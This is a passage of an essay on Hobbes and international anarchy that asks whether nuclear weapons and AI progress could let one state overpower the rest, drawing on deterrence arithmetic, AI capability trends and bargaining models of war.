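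Beitz lists international rules, such as those on post, health, trade and diplomacy, that states mostly follow without a world police force to enforce them. He also argues that states are not the only actors, since alliances, multinational companies and officials who work closely with their foreign counterparts all influence what governments do. Hobbes expected alliances to be short-lived and to lead to more fighting. Beitz admits that some alliances seem to have made war more likely, but he finds others that lasted long enough to help keep the peace.

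Beitz's case is strongest on equal power and weakest on compliance, because states are least likely to keep their agreements when their security is at stake. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full invasion in 2022, despite its large gas trade with Europe. This fits Spinoza's view that a treaty lasts only as long as the hope or fear that led to it, and that a state which complains of betrayal should blame its own foolishness. Beitz never claimed that war was over, and he places relations between states between the state of nature and domestic society.

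Most of this supports the exception for kings, although Beitz meant it as an objection to Hobbes's followers. If states were as equal, self-contained and unreliable as Hobbes's individuals, life under them ought to be about as miserable. Trade and habits of cooperation give subjects some protection in addition to their rulers' forts.

### When one blow could kill a country

Nuclear weapons were the first serious test of the belief that states are hard to destroy. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, the political scientist John Herz (1957) argued that the modern state developed because it could surround its people with a "hard shell" of fortified frontiers, which is close to Hobbes's picture of forts that uphold industry. Bombers could fly over this shell, and nuclear missiles could destroy everything inside it without a soldier crossing the border.

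Herz opened the article by saying that people assured him a nuclear stalemate had ruled out major war, yet the arms race continued and he doubted whether anyone could rely on the stalemate. He developed the argument in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), where he held that the foundations of the state system had changed too much for the traditional terms to explain it. In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), he took back some of these ideas because he now thought the territorial state would last longer than he had expected.

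John Herz was right to retract his forecast that the territorial state would disappear, since states have survived. But they have not regained the protection that nuclear weapons took away. A government can still keep out a foreign army, but no government can be confident of stopping hundreds of missiles, so its people depend on the enemy's decision not to fire them.

In an appendix to *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), the philosopher David Gauthier compared states with nuclear weapons directly to Hobbes's individuals. As Beitz reports the argument, nuclear weapons reduce inequalities between states, and so make their relations more like the natural condition of individuals. Gauthier meant that states would become equally vulnerable, even if their arsenals remained unequal. A country with ten bombs might still kill millions of people in a country with thousands, much as Hobbes's weakest man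 can kill the strongest.

Beitz answers that most states would never have nuclear weapons. Those that did would not be equally vulnerable, because some would have better defences or a greater ability to retaliate. And as long as fear of retaliation kept nuclear weapons from being used, differences in conventional forces would still make some states stronger than others. He was right that few states would have nuclear weapons. In 2026, nine of the United Nations' 193 members have them. But Gauthier's argument fits some pairs of states well, such as North Korea and the United States. North Korea is poor and isolated, yet it has tested missiles with enough range to reach American cities. No country of its size could have threatened those cities in 1940.

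The smoke from burning cities might also threaten countries that took no part in the war. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how harvests and fisheries would change if soot blocked sunlight for several years. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, mostly through hunger. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect. If the estimates are even roughly right, people could starve because of a war their own state had stayed out of.

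Bull accepted in 1981 that nuclear war might be the single, instantaneous blow that Clausewitz had thought impossible, and that it might end the physical existence of a whole people. But he denied that the world had yet become "a unit veto system", in which every state could instantly destroy every other, and he thought it might never become one.

### Why the gladiators stayed where they were

Hobbes expected the fear of death to drive individuals out of the natural condition. Some writers, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, thought that nuclear weapons should likewise drive states towards a world government. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined their reasoning in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Bull observed that fear had so far instead frozen the nuclear powers in their posture of gladiators. Many people saw this as a new guarantee of peace, which made anarchy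 among states more tolerable.

The power to kill makes Hobbes's individuals strike first, but it made nuclear states hold back. The philosopher Marshall Cohen explained why in 1987. Nuclear states can retaliate after they are attacked, and Hobbes's individuals cannot. A man who stabs his sleeping enemy has nothing more to fear from him, while a government that destroys its enemy's cities may lose its own half an hour later.

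Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Suppose, for example, that a state has 400 warheads, with 200 in underground silos, 80 at bomber bases, 80 on submarines at sea and 40 on submarines in port. An enemy attacks without warning and fires two warheads at each silo. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, so the chance that both fail and the silo survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The attack also destroys everything at the bomber bases and in port, but the enemy cannot find the submarines at sea.

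| Where the warheads are | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 200 | 8 |
| Bomber bases | 80 | 0 |
| Submarines in port | 40 | 0 |
| Submarines at sea | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 400 | 88 |

The attacker has used 400 warheads on the silos alone and destroyed 78 percent of the enemy's arsenal. In most wars that would be a crushing victory, but here the enemy still has 88 warheads. If a tenth of them malfunction and missile defences stop a fifth of the rest, about 63 will reach their targets, and no province is worth losing that many cities.

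Nearly all of the protection in this example comes from the submarines at sea. If the attacker could sink them too, 8 warheads would survive and about 6 would get through. A poorer state with 20 warheads in silos and none at sea could expect fewer than one to survive. There would still be a 56 percent chance that at least one did, so the attacker would risk losing a city. But the poorer state would be back in the position of Hobbes's individuals, strongly tempted to fire early in a crisis because its weapons might not exist an hour later.

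Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. A government could try a version of Hobbes's secret plot by giving a nuclear bomb to terrorists, who have no territory to threaten in return. But one smuggled bomb would destroy part of a city, not a whole country, and the government that supplied it would risk its own destruction if anyone traced the material.

Bull's claim that anarchy became more tolerable therefore rests on a sound mechanism, at least for relations between states with secure second-strike forces. It applies less well elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full war with each other, but the wars in Korea and Vietnam, in which they supported opposite sides, killed millions. Even the nuclear powers lost some of their independence by Spinoza's standard, because he held that a commonwealth is under another's control to the extent that it fears the other's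 power.

### Deterrence has to work every time

A country can survive the loss of a frontier fort, but one failure of nuclear deterrence could kill much of its population. The historian Campbell Craig, in *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), calls it utopian to predict that deterrence will succeed forever. His view is sound unless the yearly risk is extremely small, because the risk accumulates. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 39 percent chance over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. At a tenth of 1 percent a year, the chance over a century is still nearly 10 percent.

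Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since then would have been about 46 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been about 2 percent. The long peace is therefore good evidence against the highest estimates, but it doesn't show whether the risk has been fairly low or we have been moderately lucky.

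Luck seems to have helped prevent nuclear war at least once. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it. The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who believes war has already started.

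Whether nuclear weapons made anarchy more tolerable depends on how rare they have made great wars and how many people the next one would kill. Suppose that without them there would have been a war as deadly as the Second World War, with 60 million dead, every fifty years. That is an average of 1.2 million deaths a year. For nuclear weapons to lower that average, a nuclear war that killed five billion people would have to happen less than once in about 4,000 years, and one that killed 500 million less than once in about 400. Bull may be right, but nuclear deterrence has not existed long enough for anyone to know. This calculation also treats the loss of most of humanity as merely a larger number of deaths, which many people would reject.

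### Fatal wars and decisive wars

In what follows, a war is fatal if it could kill most of a people, and decisive if one side can win it and impose its will on the other. A fight between Hobbes's individuals is often both, because one man can kill another and take his farm, though he may later lose it to a gang.

Before nuclear weapons, wars between states were sometimes decisive but rarely destroyed the losing society. In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and replaced its government, but most Germans survived. Nuclear weapons reversed this for states that can retaliate. A full nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s could have destroyed both, and neither could reasonably expect to end up in control of the other. The American strategist Bernard Brodie anticipated this in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), where he wrote that the main purpose of armed forces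 had been to win wars but would now have to be to avert them.

Nuclear weapons weakened some of the conditions behind Hobbes's exception but not others. They shortened the time to respond to an attack from weeks to minutes and made it possible for a war to kill a whole people. But they also made it harder for any state to overpower a rival that had a secure arsenal. Rulers still needed farmers, engineers and taxpayers, so they still depended on their subjects' work.

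People in the nuclear powers have been able to work in peace for decades, although a single war might kill most of them, because each side has believed that it could not win. If one government found a way to destroy its rival's submarines and silos together, with AI or other means, a nuclear war could be fatal to the loser and decisive for the winner, as a murder is. Both governments could see that coming, and the one falling behind would have the reason Hobbes gave for striking first.

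## Whether AI could let one state overpower the rest

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the number of people a group needs to be secure depends on the enemy it fears. By this standard, a country has enough force unless its enemy's advantage is so "visible and conspicuous" that it would decide the war, which would tempt the enemy to attack.

By this measure, a country only has to make the outcome of an attack look uncertain, even if it can't match its neighbour or be sure of beating it. Because the measure depends on what the enemy believes, an imaginary advantage may tempt him as much as a real one. In chapter 20 Hobbes adds that a group is not properly a commonwealth unless it is strong enough "not to be subdued without the hazard of war". When people are plainly too weak to defend themselves together, each may run away or surrender as he thinks best.

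Nuclear weapons let even a poor state such as North Korea meet this standard, because a state that attacked it could lose a city. AI would remove that protection if it gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition holds even against nuclear-armed rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014).

A lead too small to be a decisive strategic advantage could still do a lot of harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls one such lead "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state might have it if it built a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A decisive strategic advantage would require what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", the ability to overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's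 mercy.

People who hope for military superiority through AI do not always say which of these they mean. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) takes the phrase as a sign of how threatening an American project might look to China and Russia. But in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory, and no foreign army tried to occupy Russia. A permanent 1991 would therefore be subnuclear dominance.

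Even that could weaken Hobbes's exception for kings. Few governments would start a nuclear war over a power cut, so a stronger state might repeatedly stop a rival's factories and food deliveries without provoking one. The rival would survive, but it would be less able to uphold its subjects' industry.

### The steps from faster research to conquest

The argument that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage has four steps.

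1. AI speeds up research on AI.
2. A small lead in AI therefore becomes a large one.
3. The leading state turns its better AI into military power.
4. That power is great enough to prevent nuclear retaliation.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, so it can be doubtful even if each step is likely. If each step has a 60 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has only about a 13 percent chance.

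Step 1 rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, and help factories make more of them. Each success would also attract investment to fund more of all three. The paper reports that more than half the experts in a 2023 survey expected at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks.

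Whether AI systems could improve AI at an accelerating pace depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that each time the cumulative research effort doubles, their research ability doubles r times. If r is 1, their ability doubles at a steady rate. If r is 2, each doubling of ability takes about 30 percent less time than the one before. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down. Nobody knows what r would be for systems that do not exist yet. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), doubts that growth could keep accelerating, because good ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks hold back the rest of the work.

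Katzke and Futerman name two further conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. First, military capability would have to improve extremely rapidly or suddenly. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up through their own projects or see the danger early enough to interfere. Second, superintelligence would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume these conditions for the sake of argument, to criticise people who want America to race for superintelligence, so their paper gives little reason to expect that AI will meet them.

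They say that the case for racing needs superintelligence to resemble nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance of power at once. But nuclear weapons gave the United States less power over its rival than this suggests. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway. Soviet spies had also stolen the American designs, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey the United States, though American leaders did not want another world war, so these years do not show the most that they could have done with their lead.

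### How much a lead of a few months is worth

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. If AI capability doubles every D months, a state that is L months ahead is L/D doublings ahead, and its AI is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's. With a four-month lead and a doubling time of four months, the leader's AI is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable.

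The next example adds a limit to this growth. Suppose one side's AI capability doubles every four months until it passes some threshold, then doubles every month for six months, and then stops growing. A rival goes through the same stages four months later. The table gives each side's capability as a multiple of the threshold.

| Months after the leader passes the threshold | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
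|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The leader's AI is at least four times as capable as its rival's for a little under seven months, and then the advantage disappears. The leader would have to win in that time, or at least stop the rival from catching up. If there were no limit, the ratio would stay at 16, and if doubling times kept getting shorter, it would keep rising. A small lead could therefore become overwhelming, but only if rapid growth lasted long enough for the leader to use its advantage.

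Current figures imply much smaller ratios. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a slower doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Both figures are uncertain, partly because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

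The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A seven-month lead means the best American model could do tasks about five times as long as the best Chinese one at METR's doubling time, or about three times as long at the UK institute's. That advantage is useful in business, but it is very unlikely to let the United States disarm a nuclear power.

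People also estimate the gap between states from open models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these lagged the best models by about three months on average. A state with enough chips can run an open model the day it comes out, which suggests it need not fall much further behind than that. But the lag is only a rough proxy, because a state that can run a model may not know how to build the next one, and the leading company or government may have better systems that it has not released. The number of chips matters too, since a state with ten times as many can run ten times as many copies of the same model.

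### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

The figures above would soon be out of date if an intelligence explosion had begun. AI companies say their models already do much of their research. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Rendall and colleagues say more cautiously that we are "arguably" seeing early stages of an intelligence explosion, because AI agents have become so important in AI engineering.

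So far, overall progress does not show a matching acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of capability, grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. But the speed-up began when Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code, so it probably had other causes, such as new training methods and more spending. Epoch's figures up to September 2026 show a steady rise of about 14 points a year since the speed-up began.

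AI agents also still struggle with the less routine parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. AI may be doing more of the work while the work gets harder, which would keep progress steady. Or writing code may never have been the main bottleneck, since researchers also wait for chips to run their experiments. The evidence supports the claim that AI now does a large share of AI research, but not yet that this makes capability grow faster and faster.

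### Why better AI is not the same as a stronger army

Even people who expect superintelligence soon do not assume it would automatically bring military power. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists keeping a lead over other countries and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national project.

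A ratio of 16 measures how much better one AI is at some set of tasks, not how many ships or missiles its owner has. A state whose AI designed a better torpedo in an afternoon would still need a factory, explosives, a test range and a submarine to carry it. The rival's older weapons, such as a warhead built in 1990, would also be as destructive as before.

The ratio can also understate a military advantage. Suppose finding submarines at sea depends on solving one very hard problem. A state whose AI solved it first could find every enemy submarine while its rival found none, even if the rival's AI was nearly as good. A state can also avoid most manufacturing delays with software, since it can copy a cyberweapon in seconds. A state that hoped to use a short lead would therefore probably rely more on cyberattacks than on new ships.

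Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The Spaniards' technological lead was decisive partly because the weaker side was divided. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spanish soldiers and tens of thousands of allies from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Smallpox had also killed many of the defenders. Hobbes expected weak men to join with others in the same danger, and states that were behind in AI could likewise pool their chips, scientists and spies, though they might not trust each other enough to do so.

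### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state would need a way to remove its rivals' second-strike capability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that better sensors might make the oceans "transparent" and reveal submarines, and that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher on land. A missile defence might shoot down any missiles that an attack had missed. They add that a superintelligence might invent something nobody has foreseen.

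The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in a collection from the research organisation RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks rivals could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A government could, for example, build more submarines, send out decoys, or keep its submarines in waters it controls. It could also move its launchers more often and hide them among fakes. AI could help with all of this, and Rendall and colleagues note that it might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

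The defender also has an easier task than the attacker, who has to find nearly all the defender's weapons at once. In the earlier example, 88 of a state's 400 warheads survived a surprise attack, and about 79 of those would work. Suppose the attacker had a missile defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. There would still be a 55 percent chance that at least one got through, and even at 99.9 percent the chance would be about 8 percent. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one major city in a war with China. On that view, even a defence far better than any that exists today would not be good enough.

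A small arsenal offers much less protection. If only five working warheads survived an attack, the 99 percent defence would have about a 95 percent chance of stopping them all. AI might therefore let a leading state overpower North Korea long before it could overpower Russia. The condition that no state can easily overpower the rest would then fail for some states but not others.

Missile defences can fail in ways the arithmetic leaves out, such as a single design flaw that could let many warheads through at once. An attacker might instead try to cut the enemy's communications so that nobody could order a launch, but governments have prepared for this. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

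Sceptics also argue that new weapons take years to build. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon among the writers who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The American F-35 fighter, for example, took fourteen years to get from the main development contract in 2001 to the first combat-ready squadron. Superintelligence might shorten such delays greatly by running automated factories, but someone would have to build those first. A missile shield or a worldwide network of underwater sensors is also hard to hide, and a rival who noticed it being built could add warheads or attack before it was finished.

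Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in an earlier paper, *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), that espionage might also shorten a lead. A trained AI model is a file, so a state that steals a copy has the finished product, whereas a state that stole a bomb design still had to obtain plutonium. But the thief would need enough chips to run the model, and a leading state that expected theft would guard it closely. Espionage is therefore more likely to shorten a lead over China than one over a poor country with few chips.

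The main weakness in Fearon's argument is that it relies on present ideas about what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues say that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how human beings could defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can currently conceive of it. They point out that something hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too.

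They are right about that, but being hard to imagine doesn't make something probable either. The gorillas also had no machines of their own, whereas a state a few months behind would have AI nearly as advanced working on its defence. Some obstacles are also physical, such as seawater, which absorbs most radio waves and light within a short distance, however clever whoever or whatever is searching may be. A superintelligence might still detect submarines by some faint trace that nobody has thought to look for.

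If leads in AI last only months, Fearon has the better case against a sudden victory over a state with a large and varied arsenal. His case is much weaker if one state keeps a growing lead for years, because it would have time to build what its AI designs. The sceptics do not show that large nuclear powers would stay safe then, but nobody has shown that such a lead is likely.

### What conquest would mean for the conquered

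Suppose one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, kept control of its AI, and used it to conquer the others. Hobbes did not think conquest had to make people miserable. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that subjects owe obedience to a sovereign only as long as he can protect them. "The end of obedience is protection", and people naturally obey whoever provides it, even if the sword belongs to someone else.

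In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a victor has the right to rule the defeated only if they promise to obey him in return for their lives and bodily liberty. He writes in the Review and Conclusion that a man who is killed is "overcome, but not conquered", and that a man in chains is still an enemy, who may escape if he can. A defeated man becomes a subject only when he accepts the bargain, either openly or by living under the victor's protection.

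Hobbes says an ordinary subject may submit to an enemy once its garrisons control his means of life, because his old sovereign no longer protects him. A soldier has to wait until his army can no longer hold the field or feed him. To the objection that submission helps the enemy, Hobbes replies that those who submit give up part of their property, while those who refuse lose all of it.

Hobbes also says a conqueror has no reason to treat his new subjects worse than his old ones, because a king who rules one nation by agreement and another by conquest has the same rights over both. He writes that demanding more of the conquered nation because it was conquered shows "ignorance of the rights of sovereignty". If a conqueror follows this advice, his new subjects can keep working under his protection much as before. They might even be safer, since a state that had conquered everyone would have no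 foreign enemies.

Bull tests this reasoning with a "new Alexander" who has nearly conquered the world, when other governments can no longer protect their people. He concludes that a follower of Hobbes would seem bound to submit. Statesmen have usually justified resistance to such conquerors by the balance of power or a nation's right to independence, and Bull finds neither idea in Hobbes. He even says that Hobbes gives people no reason to prefer their own sovereign to a foreign one.

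That last claim is too strong. In the Review and Conclusion, Hobbes adds a law of nature that every man is bound, as far as he can, to protect in war the authority that protects him in peace. In chapter 21 he says that when a commonwealth needs everyone who can bear arms, everyone is obliged to fight. So people do have a reason to resist the new Alexander while their own government can still protect them. Bull is right about what happens afterwards, because this duty ends once the government can no longer protect them.

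A state with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower the rest without a battle. If everybody could see that resistance was hopeless, the other states would already meet Hobbes's test for a group that can be subdued without the hazard of war. The duty to fight would then be weakest against the kind of conqueror that people fear most.

Hobbes saw that conquered people may suffer. In his later dialogue on the common law, which Bull discusses, a student asks why the English would be worse off under a foreign conqueror if their own king can already take whatever he likes. The philosopher tells him to remember William the Conqueror's time, when an Englishman who complained of his menial work got only the answer, "Thou art an Englishman". Bull thinks this a good reply but doubts that anyone could derive it from *Leviathan*. Chapter 19 does come close, since Hobbes admits there that strangers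 commonly undervalue one another, which may lead a foreign ruler to oppress his subjects. But he blames this on unskilful government rather than foreign rule itself.

Submission has not always brought protection, even when conquerors needed their subjects' labour. William left most English peasants on their land because he and his barons lived off their work, but he burned villages and crops across the north after the rebellions of 1069. The Spaniards in Mexico also wanted workers, and the Crown granted them the labour and tribute of whole towns. The native population still fell by perhaps 80 or 90 percent over the next century, mostly from disease, though forced labour and hunger made the decline worse.

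Conquest with AI might also last longer. Alexander's empire broke up after he died in 323 BC, and distance, rebellion and quarrels over the succession have ended many others. Hobbes says that every commonwealth has "many seeds of a natural mortality" because of the ignorance and passions of men. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", which could find and stop conspirators before they acted. People who accepted a bad conqueror because they had no choice would then be unable to correct the mistake.

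If one state overpowered the rest, its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Hobbes says that a banished man is no longer subject to the sovereign who banished him, and that anyone who enters another ruler's territory comes under that ruler's laws. Rival states therefore give people somewhere to escape a bad sovereign, even when the rivals are hostile to each other. Hobbes himself left England for Paris in 1640, afraid that Parliament would punish him for defending royal power, and he wrote most of *Leviathan* there.

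## Whether AI leaves states time to watch and respond

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has to stop the rival beforehand, because by definition it could not resist afterwards. Hobbes called acting first in this way "anticipation" and thought it reasonable for individuals in the natural condition, but the kings he describes mostly watch and wait.

The forts and spies in *Leviathan* suggest why anarchy may be milder among states than among individuals. An invader in 1651 had to collect soldiers, horses and bread, and his neighbour's spies would probably notice. Once he moved, the forts delayed him while the neighbour gathered an army. A king could therefore risk waiting to see what his rivals did. A man alone in the natural condition can't, because he may get no warning before he is attacked.

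AI could take away states' time to watch and respond in three ways. Progress in AI is hard to measure, so a government may not know how strong its rival is. A rival's strength could also change within months. And AI systems could make military decisions faster than leaders can think about them.

### Strength that nobody can count

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nobody could count the missiles, so people relied on boasts and guesses. Satellites later photographed the Soviet launch sites, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The photographs settled the question because launchers are large, stay in one place and all do roughly the same thing.

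AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and give some idea of how much power it uses, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. A better training method can improve a model as much as many extra chips would, and satellites can't detect it. Tests of AI capability are also imprecise, so even the people who built a system may misjudge it.

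James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this kind of uncertainty can lead sensible governments to fight. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from a war, so an even split would leave both better off. But if each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 0.6 from a war and will refuse anything less, and no division gives both of them that much.

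Two states that disagree about which is stronger could compare evidence, but Fearon argues that each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word. Strength is harder to prove when it depends on software. A government can parade a missile through its capital without weakening the missile, but if it proved that it could switch off a rival's power grid, the rival would repair the flaw that made this possible. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

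Uncertainty can discourage war. A general who suspects that his radar may fail has a good reason not to attack. But uncertainty is dangerous when both sides are optimistic, as they often have been. In August 1914, many people on both sides expected to win by Christmas.

### When a weakening state attacks

Governments that agree about their relative strength today may still fight because they expect it to change. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Its rival could promise not to exploit its advantage later, but nobody could enforce the promise. Hobbes distrusted treaties for the same reason. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the lack of enforceable promises can cause war when power shifts far enough and fast enough, even if both sides know all the facts.

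A simple calculation based on Fearon's and Powell's reasoning shows when a weakening state would attack. There are two periods, now and later, and controlling the disputed prize is worth 1 in each. The weakening state would win a war with probability p now and q later, and fighting reduces its payoff by d. If it attacks now and wins, it keeps the prize in both periods, so attacking now has an expected value of 2p − d.

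If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize now, which is worth 1. Later, the stronger rival only has to give it as much as it could get by fighting then. That is q − d, or nothing if the war would cost more than it could expect to win. So the state attacks if

2p − d > 1 + max(q − d, 0),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets. The table shows three cases in which the state has a 70 percent chance of winning now.

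| Case | q | d | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Smaller shift, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |
| Large shift, nuclear war | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |

Under this formula, the state attacks only if q and d are both below 2p − 1, which is 0.4 here. In other words, its future prospects must be poor and the losses from war must be fairly small. A state with no better than an even chance of winning today never attacks in this model, because its rival can always concede enough to prevent an attack for the moment.

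In the model, the future lasts only as long as the present, but people who worry about AI think a lead might be permanent. Suppose the future counts nine times as much. Attacking in the nuclear case is then worth 6, while waiting is still worth only 1. But the people and cities lost in a nuclear war would be missing from that long future too, so the cost, d, should also grow. If d rises from 1 to 10, attacking is worth −3. The fear of permanent defeat therefore doesn't make an all-out nuclear war reasonable.

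Governments at least say they understand the consequences. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

A smaller attack is harder to rule out. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival of the United States might attack its data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited because both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear exchange. They think an American race for superintelligence would carry a serious risk of such a war unless rivals did not see why superintelligence mattered, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race. If they are right, a close race is less likely to provoke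 an attack than a lopsided one, though it gives both sides more reason to hurry.

States have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

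In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask when a state would attack a rival's AI programme. The state's leaders would have to believe that the rival's AI gravely threatened them, that an attack would set the programme back, and that they could bear the rival's response. Few leaders facing a nuclear power would believe all three. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity", and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

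These are good reasons to think a major attack unlikely now. They would be weaker if AI progress visibly began to accelerate, since leaders could no longer dismiss it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In a crisis there, fear of falling behind in AI would add to a dispute that could already lead to war.

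### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would use sabotage long before they used missiles. They predict a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tried to dominate others through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for the balance between two states that could each retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

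They describe a series of increasingly drastic actions. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers, which might require only an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. Next, hackers or bribed insiders could quietly damage a training run so that the finished model worked badly. The state would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

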